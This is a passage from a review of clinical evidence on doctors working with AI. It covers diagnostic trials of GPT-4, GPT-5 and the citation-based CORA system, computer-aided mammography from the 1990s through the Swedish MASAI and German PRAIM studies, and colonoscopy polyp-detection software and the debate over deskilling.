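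Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reused Goh's six cases but changed how clinicians worked with the AI. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, list the disagreements and comment on each diagnosis. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's analysis first and scored 85%. The others scored 75% unaided, then 82% after revising their answers with the AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

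The redesign seems to have helped, but no group in the trial used ordinary GPT-4, and its participants were more familiar with such tools than Goh's. Clinicians who answered twice also had a second chance to think. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis.

The AI was also less independent when it went second and could see the clinician's answers. Its list then included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first, even though the researchers had told it to disregard those answers. Such agreement is therefore not independent confirmation of the clinician's diagnoses.

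In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, with 97 participants on difficult kidney cases. Participants without AI listed the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time. Those who answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion reached 57.5%, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. When participants were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in only 85 of 178 cases (48%), though this was better than the 34% that Berger and colleagues found across their datasets.

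Only one of the 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. But the 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so one in 69 may understate how often bad suggestions made correct answers wrong.

Training might also help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a separate trial by Qazi's team in which physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% when they used a language model and 42.6% when they didn't. As with the team's planted-error trial, it is unclear from these figures how much the course contributed.

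Another approach is to show physicians the evidence behind an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. With it, 46 physicians raised their score on dermatology questions from 70.8% to 82.6%. When their first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't.

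When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought there was one. The study did not assign supporting citations at random, and a physician who already finds CORA's answer convincing may be more willing to say that its source supports it. Even so, a citation that makes people use good advice more often can evidently also make bad advice harder to reject.

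| Trial | AI | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA (Llama 4) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

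Figures in different rows are not comparable, except those from Goh's and Everett's trials, because Everett's reused Goh's cases and scoring. The 87.5% for CORA comes from the 192 questions that three physicians rated. On Goh's cases, the gap between the AI and the clinicians using it fell from 16 points in the original trial to between 2 and 5 in Everett's. The gap was about 5 points in the dermatology study but almost 20 in the kidney trial, so newer models and methods have not reliably closed it. Clinicians with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of these trials.

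### Should the clinician step aside?

Eric Topol, a cardiologist, and Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the chest X-ray experiment, have urged radiology groups to consider a "division of labor", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Results from newer models add to the pressure to divide the work. In a test described by Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

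But a written case leaves out much of a doctor's work, because somebody has already interviewed and examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided which facts to write down. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician. The comparisons can also handicap the doctors. In another test that Medical Economics describes, Microsoft's system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat clinicians in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic.

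Clinicians may also know things that the AI doesn't. A cloudy area on an X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, and CheXpert had no information about coughs. The radiologists' unaided judgements contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked. This advantage will shrink as developers give models the full record, although a model still can't use a symptom that nobody has asked about.

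A different kind of objection concerns who is responsible for a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues note that most approved AI tools in the United States support a clinician's decision rather than decide alone. A society could reasonably keep a person in charge even if that made decisions somewhat less accurate. But a doctor's signature protects patients only if the doctor can catch the AI's errors, and the experiments with planted errors give little reason to rely on doctors to do so.

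Rare errors are the hardest objection to answer with existing evidence. An AI can have a better average score than doctors and still occasionally make a dangerous mistake that no doctor would make. Everett and colleagues scored 30 AI answers, all on the same six cases. Even if an AI made no dangerous mistakes in 30 unrelated cases, its true rate could be almost 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases with no such mistake. Researchers could collect that many for one finding on a chest X-ray, so a narrow task like this is a much better candidate for an AI working alone than open-ended diagnosis. They would also have to check for diseases outside the AI's list, since an X-ray with a low probability for all 14 of CheXpert's findings isn't necessarily normal.

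## Breast screening, from early computer marks to the MASAI trial

Radiologists have used software to help them read mammograms since the late 1990s. The first generation became widely used in the United States but did not help radiologists find more cancers in practice. Radiologists using a newer system did find more in a Swedish trial of over 100,000 women, where the system also selected which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

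Most women screened for breast cancer have no symptoms, and radiologists find cancer in about five or six of every 1,000. They either clear a woman or recall her for further tests, which can include a biopsy. Most recalled women don't have cancer. European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, while American practices mostly rely on one.

### The first computer marks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000 on 26 June 1998. It was the first commercial computer-aided detection (CADe) system for mammography. CADe software marks suspicious spots. SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* describes a workstation with a conveyor for X-ray films, a light table and two monitors. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram unaided, then check the computer's marks for anything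 overlooked.

The early evidence came mostly from running the software on selected old mammograms. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000), for example, examined whether the software could identify lesions that radiologists had missed. According to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, an FDA medical officer estimated that the device could mark 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists were then identifying. Such figures show how many more cancers radiologists could find if they acted on the right marks.

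In 2001, American radiologists used computer-aided detection for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for the technology in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, put the technology's cost at more than $400 million a year.

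The first large study of CADe in everyday practice appeared in 2007 and covered 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities introduced CADe between 1998 and 2002. Their recalls and biopsies then went up, but the number of cancers they found barely changed.

| Per 1,000 mammograms | Before CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |
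| of which invasive | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| of which in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 |

In situ cancers are abnormal cells that haven't spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never will. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the seven facilities saw only 156 women with cancer after introducing CADe, so the rise could easily be due to chance. If it was real, the researchers estimated that finding one more cancer took about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies.

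That study dealt with film mammograms and radiologists new to the software. Lehman and colleagues looked at 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and still found no benefit. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CADe and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CADe made no difference. However, AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported a 2008 study in which the software raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls.

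### Why the marks didn't help

Most of the marks were false. In the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues consider, CADe raises sensitivity by 20% and finds one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened. The software would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms. Alert fatigue is likely when the radiologist has to act on one mark and dismiss thousands.

Radiologists also relied on the absence of marks. Patient Care Online reported a reader study that separated the cancers the software had marked from those it hadn't. Radiologists found 82.7% of the marked cancers without CADe and 83.1% with it, so the marks mostly pointed to cancers they would have found anyway. They found 37.4% of the unmarked cancers without CADe but only 30.1% with it. At those rates, marked cancers would have to outnumber unmarked ones by about 18 to 1 for radiologists to find as many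 cancers with the software as without it.

The instruction to read unaided first should have prevented this, but a radiologist who expects a computer to check the image afterwards may look less carefully the first time. Lehman and colleagues found a similar pattern among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CADe and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CADe and 89.6% without. The team advises caution because this was a subgroup analysis and radiologists may have used CADe more often for difficult cases.

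The FDA's current rules for such devices require evidence that they improve readers' performance, according to Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. The device category excludes software meant for triage, which is the main use of the software in the Swedish trial.

### How MASAI divides the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, ran at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomised 105,934 women, mostly aged 40 to 74, after their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

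| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | No |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Yes |
| 10 (high) | Two | Yes |
| Highest 1% of scores | Two, told to recall unless the finding was obviously false | Yes |

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the software hid its marks until they chose to display them. They were instructed to do so at the end of the reading. They then decided whether to clear the woman, recall her or refer the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists, and the software never cleared or recalled anyone by itself.

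Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score first to create a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists would be less inclined to recall women with low scores and more careful not to miss a cancer in women with high ones. This approach relies on automation bias and works only if the scores are usually right.

The trial's results were published in three stages. The first, in 2023, covered 80,033 women and was mainly a safety check. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group but found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the control group. Sánchez notes that this difference just missed statistical significance. The 2025 results covered all the women and showed a clear difference, with a detection rate 29% higher in the AI group. The 2026 results added cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening.

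| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial reduced the number of readings by 44%, but the saving in time was probably smaller, because the second readings it dropped were of mammograms with lower scores, which are likely to be the quickest to read.

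### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years. These cancers are often more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others weren't visible yet. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31% of cases and nothing abnormal in the other 69%.

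MASAI's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, because finding more cancers at screening helps women only if some of those cancers would otherwise have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, designed the comparison as a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. This makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case less work for radiologists. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of standard reading.

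The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88, or 12% lower. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, below the limit of 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed the non-inferiority test. To show that it was better, the whole confidence interval would have had to be below 1. The result is compatible with a range from about 62 fewer interval cancers to 32 more per 100,000 women screened.

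The two groups in the trial differed by 11 cancers. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 41% of such trials. By a standard calculation, a trial would need over a million women, roughly ten times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it says that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptive.

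The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it isn't separate evidence that the AI prevented interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that radiologists found at screening, which was 338 of 420 (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the control group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, whether or not finding them helped patients.

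### Overdiagnosis

Those totals of 420 and 355 are puzzling at first, because randomisation should have made the two groups almost equally likely to have breast cancer. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so its total was 65 higher.

Some of the other 65 cancers probably had counterparts in the control group that were still undetected at the end of the two years. Finding such cancers early could benefit patients. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms and treating them could only do harm. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

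The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. There was no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the type most likely to be harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says this pattern suggests a genuine benefit. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were low-grade, and overdiagnosis would also produce more small tumours that hadn't spread.

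The next screening round should help show whether the extra cancers were caught early or overdiagnosed. If the AI led to earlier diagnosis of cancers that would have grown, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group next time, especially advanced ones. If many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, the control group's total across both rounds will stay lower. The comparison will be clearest if both groups are screened the same way next time. No MASAI result so far shows whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

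### The German field study

PRAIM, a study in Germany's national screening programme, was over four times as large as MASAI but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists read every mammogram. For each mammogram, each radiologist could choose whether to use viewing software with AI from the company Vara. If at least one of the two used it, the woman was in the AI group.

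Vara's software tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Unlike the marks of the 1990s, the alert appeared only when the radiologist and the model disagreed. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. The other radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

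After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). The raw rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, because radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing their software. Some used the AI viewer to get through the mammograms tagged normal quickly, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. That left the control group with more of the suspicious mammograms.

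Eisemann and colleagues hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis plan. The new method gives most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. Also adjusting for age and breast density made no difference, and a check with a made-up intervention, which should have no effect, found almost none.

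These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule out that radiologists chose their viewer for reasons the data don't record, such as how difficult an image looked. The finding on recalls depends on the adjustment. The raw rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4), while the adjusted rate was slightly lower (37.4 compared with 38.3).

PRAIM also gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. Screening found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were in situ. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough that it could be due to chance. The paper has no data on interval cancers yet.

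### Why the newer software did better

Better software is probably a large part of the explanation. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening. If the same was true in Sweden, about 294 of the 338 cancers were among the 3,800 mammograms that scored 10, or roughly one cancer for every 13 mammograms. Those odds give a radiologist good reason to look closely, whereas the old software marked nearly every woman's mammogram.

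The changed division of labour explains the reduction in work, but dropping a second reader can't by itself increase the number of cancers found. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial of 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with the old CADe software could match two readers. The single reader found almost the same share of cancers, with slightly more recalls, so CADe could already replace a second reader but didn't outperform one. PRAIM suggests that AI can increase detection even when two radiologists still read every mammogram.

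How the AI's results reach the radiologist may also affect cancer detection. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI increased detection by only 4–5%. In the Swedish study, radiologists didn't see the AI's findings until a consensus meeting, while MASAI's radiologists had the scores and marks when they first read the images. But the studies also used different software, so we can't tell from them which difference was responsible.

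MASAI's radiologists were unusually experienced. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year, and all but two had over five years' experience. In the 2007 study, only about half of the radiologists at the American facilities that adopted CADe read more than 2,000 a year. Experience can't explain the difference between MASAI's two groups, because the same radiologists read for both, rolling a die before each session to decide which. But their experience may have helped them use the AI well. They were told to recall every woman in the highest-risk category except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39%, which kept false positives almost level with the control group. Less experienced radiologists might have recalled many more healthy women.

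The most likely explanation is therefore that the scores were accurate enough to be worth following and that skilled readers could reject most of the false alarms. Like the sepsis trials, MASAI tested the software together with the way staff used it, so it can't separate these effects.

### Will it work elsewhere, and will it last?

MASAI tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine in one region of Sweden, where radiologists recalled about 2% of women. American radiologists recalled about 10% in the CADe studies, so those using a similar system there would start from very different recall habits. PRAIM's 12 sites used machines from five manufacturers, which suggests that the gain in detection isn't specific to one make. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reported that AI could increase detection by 10.4%, based on a British study.

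In the Norwegian study, a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, more than the older version did. Both versions gave it to about 45% of the interval cancers. The researchers suggest that the accuracy of AI alone may be reaching a plateau, and that the remaining problem is how best to combine it with radiologists.

How radiologists will behave after years with the software is harder to predict. Detection in MASAI was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher overall, which implies a much larger difference among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to use the AI and come to trust it more, though chance may have contributed. More trust helps when the score is high, but it could lead a radiologist to read too quickly through a low-scoring mammogram that no one else will read. In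 the experiment with false ratings, even very experienced radiologists often followed the computer when it was wrong.

Radiologists will rarely see a cancer that the software has missed. In PRAIM's AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, about 3,000 of them tagged as normal, would find such a cancer about once every two and a half years. MASAI's radiologists kept reading without AI in about half of their sessions, which may have kept them alert and in practice, but in routine use they might never read without it.

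Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, has called for continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes introduce AI, according to ecancer. Interval cancers are the best early sign that radiologists are missing more cancers, but they are few and take up to two years to appear. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year could expect about 80 interval cancers from each year's screening. If that number rose to 95 because radiologists had become less careful, the increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation without several years of data.

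## Colonoscopy and the question of deskilling

MASAI couldn't show whether radiologists would still read mammograms as well without AI after years of using it. Such a decline in unaided performance after using a tool is called deskilling. Most of the direct evidence on it comes from colonoscopy, where the same doctor may work with AI one day and without it the next.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then looks for growths called polyps while slowly withdrawing the tube. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The endoscopist can usually remove them during the procedure, so a colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it.

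CADe software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist then looks again and decides whether it is one. Many boxes are false alarms. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 26 or 27 per examination, most of which disappear almost immediately. Endoscopists miss about 26% of adenomas in a single colonoscopy, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some of those are on the screen but the endoscopist doesn't recognise them, and CADe can help with these. It can't help with the others, which are out of the camera's view.

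The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher ADRs are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or die from it. But ADR counts one tiny adenoma the same as five large ones, and it depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and older people.

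### What CADe adds

CADe has raised the ADR in randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it. Studies of routine practice have mostly found no benefit. Zhou's hospital, Stanford, tried a CADe device for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it.

The best evidence from routine practice comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides health care to US veterans. It equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with CADe between October 2022 and February 2023, while 97 others continued without it. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports the results from more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

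| | ADR before | ADR after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities with CADe | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| Facilities without CADe | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |

The difference between the two changes is about 5 percentage points, so endoscopists found an adenoma in roughly one more patient out of every 20. After adjustment, the odds of finding one were 22% higher (95% confidence interval, 15% to 28%). When the ADR is around 50%, 22% higher odds mean a likelihood about 10% higher, so GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* overstates the increase by calling it a 22% higher likelihood.

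Endoscopists at the equipped facilities didn't always use CADe, but in a survey of 124 users, about three quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. Dominitz had expected it to help endoscopists with low ADRs the most, but the gain was similar at every ADR level. Among endoscopists who started with an ADR below 40%, 55% reached 40% at facilities with CADe, compared with 20% at the other facilities, a rough indication of how many would have improved without it.

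### Small adenomas and extra follow-up

Most of the extra adenomas that CADe finds are small. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which CADe raised the ADR from 40.4% to 54.8%. The share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6–9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared 17,604 colonoscopies from before and after a Chinese hospital installed CADe. The ADR rose from 27.3% to 29.5%, but the share of patients with an adenoma of 10 mm or more stayed at about 4.9%.

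Very small adenomas are unlikely to become cancer, so it matters whether CADe also finds advanced ones, which are large or look more dangerous under the microscope. The evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled three trials of the device the VA used, covering 6,328 patients, and found no difference in detection of advanced adenomas. A larger pooled analysis cited by Zhou found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients with CADe and 11.5% without it. The VA study had no data on polyp size, but it found no increase in detection of cancers or of sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer and look quite different from ordinary adenomas.

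A higher adenoma detection rate (ADR) may predict later cancers less well when software produces it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) argues that ADR probably predicts later cancers because it reflects how thoroughly an endoscopist inspects the bowel. When software draws a box around a tiny adenoma already on the screen, it raises the ADR without making the inspection more thorough. The American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline made no recommendation on CADe because there was so little evidence about its effect on cancer and deaths. A large European trial is now measuring both, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026).

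Finding more adenomas also leads to more colonoscopies, because guidelines set the date of a patient's next examination partly by the number and size of the adenomas found. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Colonoscopy Surveillance After Polyp Removal* (Mori, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled nine randomised trials to estimate the share of patients who would have to return after three years, the most intensive schedule. CADe increased that share by 2.9 percentage points under US guidelines, a relative increase of about 35%, and from 6.1% to 7.4% under European guidelines.

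Seth Gross, the study's senior author, told The Hospitalist that newer guidelines, which allow longer intervals between colonoscopies after some polyps, may offset the increase. Patients may also have harmless polyps removed, which happened more often with CADe in a 2023 meta-analysis covered by The Hospitalist but not in the VA study.

### The Polish study

The first study to suggest that CADe causes deskilling was *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It used data from four Polish centres taking part in a trial of the software. The centres installed CADe in late 2021, and from then on it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more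 than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

| | Colonoscopies | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change, so the drop was mainly in less dangerous adenomas.

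Like the before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts, the Polish study had no comparison group, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres gave the free slots to patients on their waiting lists, who may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The endoscopists may also have rushed more, though their total workload need not have risen, because they had stopped doing screening colonoscopies. The study had no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel, so it can't show whether they rushed.

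Budzyń and colleagues reply that the recorded differences between the patients don't explain the result. The later group had more men, which should have raised the ADR. It was slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, but age can't account for much of the drop. The ADR was 35.6% in patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% in younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower the ADR by six points. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out, because the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy.

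The centre with the highest ADR (39.7%) had the largest drop, which may be due to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression to the mean does not explain the overall result well, because the ADR fell at all four centres, including the two that started low.

Critics also point to the short follow-up. The researchers chose a short period to leave less time for other changes, and argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists would hardly change on their own in a few months. But if those skills are so stable, a few months of using AI on some days also seems unlikely to erode them.

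The results with AI on also fit poorly with the deskilling explanation. In an earlier trial, this software raised the ADR by about a fifth. If the endoscopists had become worse only when working without it, their ADR with AI on should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than before they had the AI, although that difference could be due to chance. The most likely explanations are that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the endoscopists were doing worse even with the AI's help.

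Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may have exaggerated the benefit of CADe in randomised trials. If endoscopists who alternate between working with and without AI get worse without it, the AI will look more effective than it is. That may have happened in some trials, but it can't explain the VA result, because the comparison facilities had no CADe and the facilities with CADe improved on their earlier rate.

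Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it, and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that their findings don't mean doctors should avoid AI.

### No decline in Japan or Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years, with CADe installed in half of the examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 examined without it, and tracked performance with a running score of how far results were above or below an expected level. Endoscopists whose ADR had been at least 25% before CADe arrived got better at unaided colonoscopy over time. Those with lower ADRs neither improved nor declined.

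*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe doesn't deskill endoscopists. The editorial also says that the decline in Poland was worst among less experienced endoscopists, but everyone in the Polish study was highly experienced. The Japanese evidence is weaker than the editorial suggests. All the endoscopists used CADe, so the study couldn't show how much they would have improved over three years without it. Ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The study also excluded beginners, and the research team included developers of the software.

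Henry and East noticed a more worrying result in the Japanese data: endoscopists found more invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas in the group examined without CADe. They suggest that CADe may distract endoscopists with trivial polyps. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from the Japanese team, gives the rates as 1.8% without CADe and 0.7% with it for cancers, and 4.6% and 3.0% for high-grade adenomas. But the same reply reports 31 cancers without CADe and 16 with it, and 79 and 72 high-grade adenomas. With 2,356 patients in each group, the rates without CADe should be 1.3% and 3.4%. The published percentages may be shares of all the growths found, which would make CADe look worse simply because it finds more small ones.

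The difference in high-grade adenomas is therefore small, but the difference in cancers is still notable. The team points out that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, so endoscopists were unlikely to miss them with or without CADe. They think the two groups of patients more likely differed in ways the matching didn't capture.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies done by 13 Norwegian endoscopists in three phases: before CADe was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. They classed endoscopists who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study as experienced.

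| | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

CADe helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. (It is still unclear who benefits most, because the effect didn't depend on experience in the VA study, and only the more experienced endoscopists improved in Zhang and colleagues' study.) After the researchers removed CADe, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced group's 36.3% is not good evidence of a lasting gain, because the three members with the lowest rates at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which pushed up the group's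 average. The odds ratio, which adjusts for who did each examination, is close to 1.

### Do the studies disagree?

The true effect could be the same in both countries, even though the Polish study found a significant decline and the Norwegian one didn't. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.53 to 0.89 in the Polish study and 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian one, so any value from 0.76 to 0.89 is compatible with both. An odds ratio of 0.8, for example, would be a serious decline, lowering a detection rate of 28% to about 24%. If the true effect were the same, chance would produce a gap this large between the studies about 7% of the time.

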